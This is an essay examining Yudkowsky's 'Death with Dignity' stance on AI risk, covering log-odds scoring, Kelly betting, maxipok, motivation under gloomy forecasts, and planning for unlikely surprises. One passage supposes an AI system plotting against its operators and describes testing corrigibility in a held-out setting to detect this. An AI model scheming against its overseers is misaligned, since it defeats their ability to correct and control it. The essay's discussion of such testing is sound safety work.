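Another commenter objected that log odds are a strange thing to maximise. In the standard theory of rational choice, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a consistent agent behaves as if it gave each outcome a utility and chose the action with the highest expected utility. If the only outcomes are survival and extinction, an agent that prefers survival should therefore always choose the plan with the highest total probability of survival.

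Suppose one plan has an even chance of leaving humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, and another plan offers 0.5% for certain. The gamble is better, because it gives a 0.55% chance overall. But the log odds of its two possible results are −9.96 and −6.63, which average −8.30, the same score as a certain 0.32% chance. The safe plan scores higher, at −7.64. Somebody who maximises average log odds would therefore choose the safe plan and give up 0.05 percentage points of survival probability for no benefit.

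The ranking also depends on whether one takes the log odds before or after averaging. The gamble's overall chance is 0.55%, which gives a log-odds score of −7.50 and beats the safe plan. If one instead takes the log odds of each result and then averages them, the same gamble loses to the safe plan.

The comment explains this by mistakenly calling the logarithm convex. It is concave, so it penalises a fall more than it rewards an equal rise. Log odds are concave only below 50%. Above that they are convex, and the agent errs in the opposite direction. For example, an even gamble between a 99% and a 99.9% chance of survival gives a 99.45% chance overall, which is worse than a sure 99.5%, but the gamble has higher average log odds. An agent maximising average log odds would therefore be too cautious when survival is unlikely and too reckless when it is likely.

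Someone who cared only about the score might also avoid learning things. Suppose people think humanity has a 0.55% chance of survival, and a free study would show whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability. The study doesn't itself change the chance of survival, and it might help people choose what to do next. But it lowers their expected score from −7.50 to −8.30, so this person would pay to have it cancelled. In standard decision theory, free information never makes a lone decision-maker worse off on average.

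The commenter also asked which kinds of uncertainty should count. Some uncertainty may concern chance events, and some may concern fixed facts that nobody has worked out, such as whether a certain alignment method can work at all. An agent who averages log odds has to decide which kinds to average over, and the choice affects the answer. Someone who knew everything relevant would give survival a probability of 0 or 1, where log odds are infinite.

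None of this matters if people calculate the overall probability of survival under each plan and convert it to log odds only at the end, because the plan with the highest probability then also has the highest log odds, as the commenter acknowledged. Another reader, Vaniver, added that a unit of measurement is not the same as a utility, since he measures his wealth in dollars without valuing every dollar equally. But the post asks people to aim for dignity, and an aim is more like a utility than a unit of measurement is. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a sympathetic summary on LessWrong, concedes that replacing survival with dignity as the goal may change which policy looks best. It argues only that this distorts decisions less than false hope would.

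### Yudkowsky's reply about betting

Yudkowsky replied by comparing dignity to a gambler's bankroll. He would turn down a bet with a 51% chance of doubling his money and a 49% chance of bankruptcy, even though it makes money on average, if he expected more chances to bet later. Playing for log odds makes sense for the same reason, he argued, under three conditions:

- There will be later opportunities to improve the log odds.
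- There won't be later opportunities that simply hand over a large lump of probability.
- The game lasts long enough to reach the point where further gains are worth less.

Gamblers know this approach as the Kelly criterion. *The Kelly Criterion*, a tutorial on a Stanford website, uses the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and a player who starts with $100 and can bet 300 times. Betting $1 each time is safe and earns $60 on average. The tutorial's better strategy is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, an idea that goes back to Bernoulli and that John Larry Kelly rediscovered in 1956. For this coin, that means betting 20% of the bankroll each time, and a player who gets the expected 180 heads ends with about $42,000. Betting everything each time gives an even higher average, but only because of the tiny chance of winning all 300 bets, and the player almost certainly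 goes broke.

The third condition matters a great deal. Suppose a civilisation with a 0.1% chance of survival repeatedly takes Yudkowsky's bad bet, which has a 51% chance of doubling the odds of survival and a 49% chance of reducing them to zero. One round raises the overall chance of survival slightly, to 0.102%, and five rounds raise it to 0.107%. By ten rounds it has fallen to 0.060%, well below the original 0.1%. Early on, doubling the odds almost doubles the probability, so the bets are just worth taking. Later, the probability can't keep doubling because it is closer to 100%, but the risk of ruin in each round stays the same. A rule of protecting one's log odds is therefore too cautious for the first few bets, but becomes good advice if people face a long series of them.

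Yudkowsky distinguished between long-term play, in which people aim for the probability of survival, and short-term play, in which they seek improvements in log odds that can build on one another. He recommended short-term play only until humanity is out of the "basement" of the curve. On this view, survival remains the goal, and dignity is a rule of thumb for choosing the next move. The commenter who had raised the objection found this explanation very clarifying and thought it belonged in the post.

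The commenter also offered two comparisons from computer science. A program can solve a puzzle with many constraints by changing one thing at a time to reduce the number it violates, although the puzzle isn't solved until it violates none. Researchers who train a system to play a long game may reward it for each level it clears, although they want it to finish the game. Intermediate scores like these are useful when the real goal is too far away to guide the next step. They can also mislead, since a program may get stuck with one constraint still violated.

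The commenter's remaining doubt was based on conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% who was sure of gaining ten bits over the coming years would be sure of reaching 50.6%, and so should believe 50.6% now. Someone who does believe 0.1% can give at most about a 1-in-500 chance to ever reaching 50.6%. People therefore can't expect their own probability to rise steadily, the way a gambler with a coin biased in their favor can expect to get steadily richer.

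The commenter wasn't sure how far this abstract point should move anyone. It is less of a problem if people keep to the original definition, which compares the world with a project to the world without it. A forecaster who says 0.1% has already allowed for the good work that people will probably do, so each project can add one bit compared with its absence while the forecast stays the same. Yudkowsky's post describes something similar, with a few projects adding a few bits and a run of bad news that sensible forecasters had expected in general, if not in detail. The bankroll comparison works better for things people can build up over time, such as skills, tools and trust, than for the forecast.

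### Maxipok, and when bits mislead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed a simpler rule years earlier. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, traces it to his paper "Astronomical Waste". There he argued that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for people who want the greatest total welfare and are neutral about risk. He later turned the idea into a rule of thumb called maxipok, under which people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

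One reader asked in the comments whether maximizing dignity ever leads to a different choice from maxipok (maximizing the probability of an OK outcome), and why Yudkowsky used logarithms. The two rules agree on any single choice between plans with known overall chances, provided that "survival" and "OK outcome" mean the same thing. Another commenter read the post as maxipok plus some claims about the situation: the chance of success is low by default, most plans that seem to offer a decent chance are illusions that people accept because they feel there has to be a plan, and there may still be many partial plans that would help a real one if it ever appeared. For instance, electing a president who reasons carefully wouldn't solve alignment, but it would make a warning letter from a modern Einstein more likely to work. Counting in bits gives such partial plans some credit that a person looking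 at whole percentage points would miss.

Both rules ignore how good the future is once humanity has avoided catastrophe. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) imagines a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If survival without this government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the status quo is worth 99 on average and the world government 95. Maxipok still favours the world government, and the dignity rule favours it infinitely, because the log odds of survival become infinite when its probability rises from 99% to 100%. *Against Maxipok* attributes the problem to an assumption that possible futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, with little in between.

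The objection that dignity counts only survival is much weaker in the world Yudkowsky describes, where survival is unlikely. If the chance of survival is 99%, one more bit of dignity raises it by about half a percentage point, so even a 1% loss in the value of the future would outweigh the gain. If the chance is 0.1%, one more bit nearly doubles it, which would be worth having even if the future became 40% less valuable.

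Low odds create the opposite problem when effort could go to something else. One commenter considered a plan to spend $10 billion on reducing the chance of 10 billion deaths by 0.01 percentage points. It would save a million lives on average, at $10,000 each, and the commenter judged this worse value than the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets. The cost per life is the same whatever the starting odds. But the plan adds about 0.14 bits of dignity if humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival, and about 240 times less if it has a 50% chance. Someone who looked only at the bits would think the money did far more good when survival was less likely.

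The commenter's sum counts only people who would otherwise be killed. Bensinger thought the long-term future was so much larger than anything at stake in the next few decades that giving up on it was an arithmetic error. But he agreed that hard work would obviously not be worth doing if it could only raise humanity's chances from one in a googolplex to five in a googolplex (a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). That work would still earn 2.3 bits of dignity, more than the breakthrough in Christiano's example. Bensinger did not think the real odds were anywhere near that low, and he considered even 1 in 100 much too high to justify giving up.

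The measure works well for comparing AI with other threats to survival. One reader asked whether people should turn to those threats if AI was so hopeless. Suppose humanity's overall chance of survival is 0.1%, after accounting for a separate 10% risk of dying in a pandemic. Removing the pandemic risk completely would raise the chance to 0.111%, a gain of about 0.15 bits. Doubling the odds of surviving AI would be worth nearly seven times as much, so a person who cared only about survival and found both equally feasible should keep working on AI. The measure can't compare work on AI with bed nets, because the benefit of a bed net isn't a change in humanity's odds.

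Yudkowsky also explains his own effort in terms of probability. He says he worked hardest in the years when survival looked close to an even chance, because the curve is steepest there and the same gain in log odds adds the most probability. If only dignity counted, a bit earned in 2022 would have been worth as much as one earned in those years, and he would have had no reason to slow down when the odds got worse.

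## Why aim for dignity when the goal is survival?

Yudkowsky wants humanity to survive, and he offers dignity as a goal people can care about when survival looks out of reach. A perfectly steady person wouldn't need this second goal, since they could work out which project helps most and work on it. His reasons for changing the goal are therefore mostly psychological.

### The emotional reasons

Very small probabilities rarely motivate people, even when a lot depends on them. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival and a project doubles it. With about eight billion people alive, that saves about eight million lives on average, before counting anyone born later. If the chance starts at 1 in 100,000, doubling it still saves about 80,000. Both gains look negligible as percentages, which is why Yudkowsky counts doublings instead.

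Another LessWrong post, *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, finds motivation in expected utility (EU), the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. The post credits Ryan Greenblatt with the thought that trying hard is still worth roughly a planetary civilisation in expectation, even if it is no longer worth a cosmic one. Someone motivated by that calculation has little need for dignity as a goal. Yudkowsky is addressing people who understand the calculation but still can't bring themselves to act.

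His next reason is that dignity is attainable. He tells readers not to invest all their emotion in a reward they probably won't get, and to focus on one they can get. A researcher can finish a useful piece of work this year, but survival depends on thousands of other people. Ladish, who rejects dignity as the goal, agrees in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that a realistic goal can help with motivation.

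Dignity isn't the only goal within reach, however. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* is by a man who became a parent while believing the world was doomed. His wife wrote to their infant daughter that they might not be able to offer her a good world, but hoped to give her a good childhood. Parents can do that even if the forecast of doom is right. But a good childhood earns no dignity in Yudkowsky's sense, because it doesn't improve humanity's odds of survival.

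The stance also gives people less reason to deceive themselves. Someone whose sense of worth depends on saving the world has a strong motive to believe their own project will do it. Yudkowsky described a version of this problem in a 2023 session with the hosts of the podcast Bankless (*Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*). He said people arrive desperate to help, win a grant, need to show the funder progress, and end up doing pretend work. A researcher who can take pride in finding out that an approach fails has less to lose by admitting it, though the funder will still want to see progress. This reason for the stance applies even to people with a low P(doom), since they can fool themselves about a favourite project too.

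Avoiding regret is another reason to try. Yudkowsky defends MIRI by saying that its attempt spared people from wondering whether trying would have been enough. This argument supports a first attempt better than a tenth, because another failure of the same approach resolves much less of that doubt. It also assumes that people will have time to look back, which a sudden catastrophe might not allow.

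Finally, aiming for dignity lets people pace themselves, as Yudkowsky did when he eased off after burning himself out. If only survival counts, there is never a good time to rest, because any hour off might be the one that mattered. Someone who counts dignity can take a break because of what they have already earned. But people can also use what they have earned as an excuse to stop altogether, and the prospect of earning slightly more only mildly discourages this.

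### Three ways out of paralysis

The summary *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* starts with somebody who cares about survival but thinks nothing they can do has a decent chance of achieving it. People in this position often do nothing. They may lie in bed depressed, or spend a large tech salary on short-term pleasures. The summary suggests they can get out of this position by changing their psychology, beliefs or goals.

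To change their psychology, they would have to want survival as much as before, believe the same odds, and work anyway. The summary calls this option ideal but, judging from history, very hard. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* recommends a form of it, in which people feel the blow when the forecast gets worse and then carry on as usual, because gloom is only useful when it concerns something they can affect. Other writers in the same community describe learning to hear bad news without suffering, and drawing resolve from it instead of guilt. Their accounts suggest that some people can do this, but don't show how many.

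To change their beliefs, they would have to persuade themselves that something they can do will probably work. The summary calls this "hope", but most philosophers use the word differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) describes the standard account of hope as desiring an outcome and believing it is possible. Optimism adds the belief that the outcome is likely. A patient can therefore hope for a miraculous cure without expecting one.

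In this sense Yudkowsky still hopes. When a Bankless host asked how much room he left for a solution nobody can yet see, he replied that this hope was "all that's left, and all that I'm pursuing". He compared it to hoping that a stage-four cancer patient's body will suddenly fight off the disease. The other host had quoted a line he attributed to somebody at MIRI, "We've given up hope, but not the fight". On the standard account, they had given up optimism rather than hope.

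Philosophers disagree about how hope gets people to act, which bears on whether anyone needs to change goals at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Philip Pettit thinks that serious hope means acting as if the outcome had a good chance of happening. This is close to what Yudkowsky forbids, although Pettit doesn't require the person to believe the chance is good. Adrienne Martin objects that hopeful people usually accept the odds as they are and consider them good enough to try. For example, a patient might join a drug trial that helps one person in a hundred but make no plans that depend on a cure.

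Martin's kind of hope looks like a fourth way out, because a person could keep survival as the goal, believe the true odds and still be moved to act. The more people can do this, the fewer need dignity as a substitute. Such hope may not be available at the very lowest odds, since some philosophers think hope is rational only above some minimum probability.

Two people can also want the same outcome and consider it equally likely, yet one hopes while the other despairs. Andrew Chignell's explanation is that the hopeful person focuses on the outcome being possible, while the despairing person focuses on how improbable it is. If he is right, "death with dignity" is an odd slogan for people who need to keep going, because it draws attention to the likely failure. Counting bits is better in this respect, since it directs attention to what people can still improve.

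Yudkowsky himself proposes changing the goal from survival, which either happens or doesn't, to raising the log odds of survival. People can always raise them a little further, so there is always something left to achieve. The summary compares this to soldiers facing awful odds who resolve to fight to their last breath instead of telling themselves that a miracle will save them.

According to the summary, changing a goal and adopting a false belief are both risky, but changing the goal is better because a false belief can lead to others through inference. Suppose a researcher decides that her alignment method will probably work. She then has to explain away the evidence against it, and she may misjudge rival methods or how urgently anyone needs a backup. If she changes only her goal, her beliefs about the world stay accurate.

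That is a real advantage, but a wrong goal is harder to correct than a false belief, because no experiment will show the researcher that she has adopted one. The summary compares the change to "trying to try" instead of trying. Yudkowsky warned in a 2008 essay with that phrase as its title that people who aim only to maximise their chance of success can easily convince themselves that they have done so with the first plan they think of. His warning applies to dignity too, since it is an aim of this kind.

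In *Evidence and Agency*, the philosopher Berislav Marušić takes up a related worry about how people can sincerely resolve to do things at which they will probably fail. If someone who keeps 30% of her exercise resolutions resolves to run a marathon, Marušić thinks she can rationally believe that she will run it, because it is up to her whether she keeps training. She couldn't rationally believe this if she always trained but a lottery gave her only a 30% chance of a place. For any one person, humanity's survival is much more like the lottery, so his argument doesn't show that anyone can rationally believe humanity will survive.

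In 3:AM's *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, an interview about the book, Marušić rejects the idea that people in this position should commit themselves only to trying, at least as a general solution. Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, argues that when success is entirely up to somebody, it is always wrong for them to promise only to try. Such a promise disguises a choice as something that circumstances might prevent. He thinks this is often true even when success is only partly up to them.

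Nobody can solve alignment just by deciding to, so a researcher who aims to improve the odds is being honest about what she controls. But if a company that could keep dangerous code secret promises only to *try* not to publish it, the company is hiding the fact that it could decide this today. Dignity is therefore a better aim for humanity's fate as a whole than for the parts of it that somebody can decide.

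### Dignity as a quick judgement

Another argument for dignity is that people who can't see any difference between two plans in the odds of survival may still be able to tell which is more dignified. Yudkowsky calls dignity a heuristic that gives the same answer as a careful expected-utility argument, but much faster.

Yudkowsky used the idea of dignity in the Bankless session to compare two things a company might do with an AI system that it can't make safe. It could tell the world how the system works, or keep this secret while looking for a solution. He expected everybody to die either way. Nobody could give a reliable figure for the difference in the odds of survival, but he readily called publication less dignified.

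Aiming for dignity is a useful shortcut if people's sense of dignity reflects what usually helps with hard problems, such as taking warnings seriously. It doesn't help them choose between two respectable plans. A funder may find interpretability research and work on an international agreement equally dignified, and would still need to estimate which improves the odds of survival more.

Aiming for dignity can also favour the more impressive plan. A safety researcher might resign in public with a moving letter, or spend the same months improving the company's computer security to protect its models from theft. The letter may feel more dignified, but the security work might do more for survival. Someone who never checks how each plan affects the odds of survival would not find out which helps more.

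### Is dignity worth anything if everyone dies?

Bensinger reads dignity as a proxy for survival. In the comments on the 2022 post, he described maximising dignity as "just a reframe" of maximising the probability that humanity survives and flourishes. He wrote that the reframing was meant to guard against wishful thinking. Yudkowsky's definition supports this reading, as does his scorn for the idea that dignity means accepting death.

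In other passages, Yudkowsky seems to value dignity even if it saves nobody. He writes of "a better look on our tombstone" and says that people could feel slightly prouder to have belonged to a species in which somebody saw the danger, even though he expects nobody to listen. In the Bankless session, he imagined a company that keeps its work secret while its competitors go ahead and kill everyone. He considered this more dignified because the company would at least not have "personally slaughtered Earth".

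The two readings can give different answers. Suppose two companies are each about to release a system that would certainly kill everyone on the same day, and only one company stops. Humanity's odds haven't changed, so that company earns no dignity by the formula, though it earns some by the standard of the Bankless remark. Most people would probably agree that it matters whether one does the killing oneself, which log odds can't measure.

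One commenter objected that dignity exists only in human minds, so it won't matter if no humans are left. He wrote that nature grades people on what happens, "not how hard we try". Another reader replied that dignity in the post means reducing the risk. If Bensinger is right, this answers the objection, because dignity then matters only for the sake of futures in which someone survives.

The objection has more force against the tombstone, which nobody would be there to read. But the daughter's good childhood would be good while it lasted. Luc Bovens, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes a similar case for hope. Even people who can't affect an outcome may enjoy imagining it, learn about themselves by hoping, and express love for another person by hoping on their behalf. In the same way, people alive now can value having faced the danger honestly, whether or not anyone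 remembers it.

In *Perpetual Struggle*, the philosopher Kathryn Norlock considers a different hopeless situation. She argues that people will never end the great evils that humans cause, and that they are better off knowing this than imagining perfect progress. They can still resist those evils, improve the lives of victims and enjoy themselves. She thinks this outlook can sustain moral motivation and even cheer.

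Norlock's argument supports Yudkowsky's claim that people can work without expecting to win. However, the people she describes achieve something even if they don't win. Someone who shelters a refugee has helped that refugee even if another war follows, whereas a researcher who raises humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% has helped nobody if everyone then dies. Her reasoning therefore applies more directly to the good childhood than to dignity as Yudkowsky defines it.

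Both readings also pose a problem for the emotional argument. If dignity only means better odds of survival, it is hard to see why it should comfort someone who is unmoved by the odds themselves. If dignity has value of its own, it can comfort people, but they may then pursue it at the expense of survival.

An emergency doctor chooses the treatment she thinks gives the patient the best chance, and if the patient dies, she can still be proud of having chosen well. People who adopt the stance could likewise choose whatever they think gives humanity the best chance of survival, and take the same pride in the decision. But a doctor treats many patients, and over time their survival rates show her whether her judgement is good. Nobody can check their judgement about human extinction that way.

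Without such a check, people may start trying to look dignified. Yudkowsky's post condemns people who choose easy, irrelevant problems to create an illusion of progress. A commenter elsewhere insisted that dignity comes from improving the odds, not from making attempts. Yet the talk of tombstones is about appearances, and so is one of the post's examples, in which managers receive a heroic warning and then find reasonable-sounding grounds to go ahead.

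A company could easily stage that example by paying for a warning system, publishing a paper about it, holding a solemn meeting when the alarm went off, and then releasing its AI as planned. If the managers had decided beforehand to ignore any warning, and nobody outside the company acted on the warning, the exercise would have earned no dignity.

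## Should people plan for the unlikely cases in which survival is possible?

Someone who accepts a gloomy forecast still has to decide which possible futures to plan for, and may be tempted to plan only for those in which a plan could work. Suppose a researcher thinks everyone will die unless some fact X is true, for instance that AI systems easily pick up human values from human writing. Her work might save everyone if X is true, but it will make no difference if X is false. All the expected value of her work therefore lies in the futures where X is true, so she may as well act as if it is.

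The argument has force. If two plans lead to the same result when X is false, the choice between them should depend only on what they do when X is true, however unlikely X is. A patient whose disease will be fatal unless a harmless drug works has good reason to take the drug, even if it helps only one person in a hundred and the patient doesn't believe it will work.

In the second question of the 2022 post, Yudkowsky's imagined reader uses this argument to defend a clever scheme for saving the world, despite strong reasons to think the scheme is doomed. Yudkowsky replies that the reader has escaped into a fake world that is easier to save. He then gives several practical reasons to think such schemes are bad bets.

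### Why Yudkowsky rejects the argument

Yudkowsky thinks people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. A researcher who has already made one may learn that a rival company is close to building AGI, and assume that the rival is careful, since otherwise everyone is dead anyway. She may then assume that its managers will listen to warnings, that spies won't steal its code and that governments will restrain everyone else. If each of these five assumptions has a 20% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all are true is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so she is planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. Yudkowsky says that if expected utility ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, people could do it exactly once, and those who reason this way usually don't keep track of how many such assumptions they have made.

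The probability falls less sharply if the assumptions tend to be true together. If the first has a 20% chance of being true, and each of the others has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 8.2%. Planning for the possibility that alignment is easy in general is therefore easier to defend than planning that relies on five unrelated lucky outcomes.

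Yudkowsky expects that if anyone survives, it will be because of a surprise. But some surprise is much more likely than the particular one a person hopes for. If there were a hundred unrelated surprises, each with a 0.1% chance of happening and each enough to make alignment feasible, the chance of at least one would be about 9.5%. A team that prepared for only one of them would probably never use its preparation. A team whose preparation was a tenth as useful, but helped with whichever surprise happened, would do nearly ten times better on average.

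Concentrating on one possible surprise makes more sense than preparing for many if that one accounts for most of the total chance of survival. In its summary of the 2021 conversations, MIRI reported Yudkowsky's view that no specific "miracle" seemed likely enough to be worth focusing on. Someone who sees one line of research as especially promising could accept his reasoning and still concentrate on that research.

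He also distrusts the chances people give their own schemes. If a plan in a complicated, untested field seems at first to have a 40% chance of working, he says, its real chance is 0%. He might give only 50% to a plan he thought would definitely work in theory. These figures are a rule of thumb, offered without data. As with his rocket comparison, a large discount is reasonable for a plan that needs many parts to work. But someone who rounded down to zero would abandon ten independent plans with a real 5% chance each, which together would have a 40% chance of producing at least one success.

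His last objection is that desperate schemes take money and people away from more realistic work, and that their inventors tend to dismiss criticism by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. Vaniver, a reader who defended the post, compared these inventors to a man who devotes his life to building a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. The man can't bring himself to give up as the evidence against time travel grows, although he might have invented a flying car instead.

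In a more realistic case from the September 2021 chat, a guest asked about making the public afraid of AGI research so that every project would become harder. Yudkowsky wondered what this would achieve beyond a delay of three months or perhaps two years. If a technical breakthrough then arrived, a frightened public might prevent anyone from running the project that could use it. He suspected that people were drawn to the idea because they felt they had to do something.

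The guests weren't convinced. One doubted that fear would be close to certain to block a later project, and another guessed that public opposition had slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that the public had disliked genetic modification from the start, so the example didn't show that anybody could direct a panic toward a chosen goal. His reply weakens the case for trying to cause a panic, but a delay could still be valuable if researchers used it well.

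### Preparing for a surprise nobody can name

Yudkowsky's alternative is to keep working on the problem as it appears to be, in ways that would also help if it turned out to be easier. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, told him he hadn't taken this as practical advice because the word "miracle" suggested such a tiny probability. Ngo asked whether the chance of a miracle saving humanity was above or below 10%. Yudkowsky said it was below, but largely because people seemed so unprepared to use a miracle if one came.

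His answer separates two quantities:

chance of rescue = chance of a useful surprise × chance that people can use it

If a surprise that makes rescue possible has an 8% chance of happening, and people would have a 5% chance of being able to use it, the chance of rescue is 0.4%. Researchers may not be able to make a surprise more likely, but if they double the chance that people can use one, they double the chance of rescue and earn about one bit of dignity.

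MIRI's summary lists three things that would help in many scenarios: the private machine-learning projects Yudkowsky had asked for in the chat, more secrecy in AI research generally, and more exceptional researchers with new ideas. He wanted secrecy because even a breakthrough in alignment would take time to turn into a working system. He expected the usual habits of AI research to use up that time:

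1. Researchers publish their progress toward AGI because publication earns them status and higher pay.
2. When AGI is obviously close, the leading company stops publishing, but its competitors already have nearly everything they need.
3. Competitors start to catch up about three months later, and one of them goes ahead.

A breakthrough that needs two more years of work would therefore come too late, unless the leading group had started keeping secrets long before it seemed necessary. Yudkowsky wanted DeepMind to let researchers form small groups whose results even their colleagues couldn't see, and to promote people for work they never published. He thought a secret shared by 150 employees would leak, either in casual conversation or through theft once the danger became obvious.

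Bensinger gave a broader list after a reader asked what alignment researchers should do if Yudkowsky expected most of their approaches to fail. He recommended helping people in the field, and in machine learning generally, to think more clearly and resolve their major disagreements. He also wanted more attempts at alignment, especially new ones, and better ways to understand what AI models are doing. He said some people could help indirectly, for example by recruiting physicists who might see the problem differently. He also suggested building strong teams in advance, such as by making an organisation like Redwood Research, then a new alignment group, world-class at running machine-learning experiments, so that it would be ready if somebody found an idea worth testing.

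Bensinger also recommended thinking about the more plausible miracles, what early evidence of each would look like, and how to respond. The stance therefore allows some conditional planning. For example, a team can plan for a sudden advance in interpretability without expecting one.

Some preparation is ordinary good practice. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, a collection of passages from the 2021 conversations, includes a ranking of ways to test whether a system accepts correction. Developers can train the system in simpler settings and test it in a more complicated one where they could still detect a plot against the operators. Yudkowsky considers it less dignified to train on the test setting too, which would leave developers unable to test whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. He expects everyone to die even if developers keep the test setting separate,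 but if alignment is easier than he thinks, a proper test might reveal a problem they could fix.

Readers on LessWrong looked for other projects of this kind. One suggested research on transferring knowledge from AI systems to people, so that human go masters could learn enough from the best go programs to beat them. Doctors could use similar methods to learn from diagnostic systems, and people might get better at noticing where an AI system was going wrong. Another reader suggested reducing poverty so that more talented people could work on the world's problems. The person who had asked for ideas objected that this would also lead to more people making AI more capable. Almost any good work helps in some possible future, so people still have to estimate which work helps most.

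Even general preparation helps with some surprises more than others. Secrecy helps if the surprise is a technical idea that one trustworthy group needs time to develop. But it could do harm if the surprise is that governments become willing to act, because officials would need evidence that the companies had kept to themselves. Yudkowsky thought it more than 50% likely that a given government, such as that of the US or the UK, would prepare for AGI no better than it had prepared for pandemics before 2020. That still leaves a substantial chance of better preparation, and more openness might increase that chance.

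### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish proposed a different way to think about long odds in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. The phrase "play to your outs" came up in a discussion with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix, when Rose mentioned a strategy from the card game Magic: The Gathering. Wizards of the Coast, the game's publisher, defines an out as a card or situation that a player needs to win.

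The publisher's example is a professional match in which Craig Jones was losing badly to Olivier Ruel. Jones drew Char, a damage spell that he could aim at a creature or at Ruel. The obvious play was to destroy Ruel's best creature, but that would only have delayed Jones's defeat by a few turns. He aimed the spell at Ruel instead, which would win the game only if his next card could deal the rest of the damage he needed. He drew Lightning Helix, another damage spell, and dealt the last three points.

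Wizards of the Coast illustrates the reasoning with the example of a player who can recover only by drawing End Hostilities, a card that clears the creatures from the board. The player can prepare for that draw by keeping one creature safe in hand and giving up another to protect their life total.

| | The card doesn't come | The card comes |
|---|---|---|
| Play normally | Lose | Probably lose, from a weak position |
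| Play as if the card is coming | Lose | Probably win |

A player gives up nothing by preparing for the card, because without it the player loses anyway. This reasoning is correct in the card game, but Yudkowsky rejects it for AI.

Ladish says he isn't telling people to assume that some unlikely scheme will work. Card players know what is in the deck, but people facing AI risk don't know what their outs are, so somebody playing to their outs may spend most of their time looking for them. They might search for new alignment strategies, talented researchers, or policies that would gain time. Ladish thinks this strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's and that only the mindset differs. He finds it more motivating to imagine playing than dying.

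He does defend one kind of conditional planning. A successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks people may work on one of them even if the others are unlikely. If survival requires five separate conditions, each with a 20% chance, the overall chance is again 0.032%, but here it is low because the problem is difficult, not because of anyone's wishful thinking. Raising the chance of one condition from 20% to 40% doubles the overall chance to 0.064%. The overall chance would also double if the other four conditions were much less likely, so people working on one condition don't need to pretend that the others will be met.

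Ladish is right, provided the condition is necessary for survival. Otherwise, a researcher who doubles the condition's probability may achieve nothing. Yudkowsky's objection applies to someone who ignores the other four conditions when judging how safe a system is, or who refuses to help people working on them.

### What Ladish's critics said

Joe Collman, a commenter, thought the biggest problem was that people facing AI, unlike card players, do not know their outs. They may mistake something for an out, and the outs they know may be a small share of the total. Someone who sees only one way to win may unknowingly destroy several others. Collman suggested that anyone adopting the phrase first imagine a person repeatedly screaming at them that they will never know all their outs.

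Another commenter added that outs can be hard to identify even in a slightly more complicated game. If one out is that the next few turns go better than expected, the player should usually make generally good moves instead of gambling on a particular card. The commenter thought it better to drop the card-game language if the advice amounted to learning more about the situation.

Ladish agreed that finding outs was very hard, and said he didn't know of any. He was working on things that an out might require, and hoped somebody would find one. He still expected that in most worlds where humanity survives, some people found an out and played to it.

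As Yudkowsky pictures survival, people keep improving a situation that looks hopeless, and then something unexpected gives them a chance. The two strategies are therefore less alike than Ladish suggests. Someone who expects to find an out will spend more effort looking for a complete route to survival, while someone who expects a surprise they can't identify in advance will spend more on general readiness. One commenter compared the second approach to a programmer tidying up code without knowing where the bugs are.

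But people can sometimes name outs in advance. In 2022, a commenter suggested that a less advanced AI system might cause a damaging incident that made headlines and gave people a slim chance to rein in research. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was roughly such an incident, and OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. People who had prepared proposals for such an incident would have been better placed to use the opportunity, even if they had thought it unlikely.

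Coordination is another difficulty. One critic expected that a hundred people without shared leadership, each playing to their outs, would work against each other. One group might try to make the public afraid of AI companies while another tried to win those companies' trust. Jones chose all his own moves, so he didn't have this problem. The critic also thought Ladish's warnings against bad plans were too vague to reassure anyone. Ladish replied that he had pointed to Yudkowsky's warnings, and that he saw more danger in people failing to look for good plans than in their making dangerous ones.

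Critics also feared that the phrase would encourage rash acts. One argued that inventing a plan that does enormous damage is much easier than inventing one that solves the problem, so a few reckless people could outweigh many sensible ones. Ladish called this a legitimate concern but answered that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work, and that people drawn to them tend to carry them out badly. He cited the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That example is only partly reassuring, since the cult's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

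Finally, playing to an out may not be worth the sacrifices it requires. In Magic, any win is better than any loss, but outside the game people also care about what they give up to win. One commenter observed that a painful measure might be worthwhile if it improved humanity's chances by 2%, but not if it improved them by 0.02%. Someone who cared only about winning would take the measure in both cases if there was nothing better.

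### When an unlikely assumption is a sound basis for a plan

The argument for acting as if X is true depends on the claim that everyone will certainly die otherwise, so a small chance of survival without X can be enough to defeat it. Suppose X has a 2% chance of being true, and a plan based on it would then raise humanity's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. On average this adds 0.2 points. Suppose also that humanity has a 0.5% chance if X is false, and that the plan reduces this to 0.2% by using up money and goodwill. On average this subtracts 0.29 points, so the plan does more harm than good. Someone who rounded the 0.5% down to zero would miss this loss and judge the plan an excellent bet.

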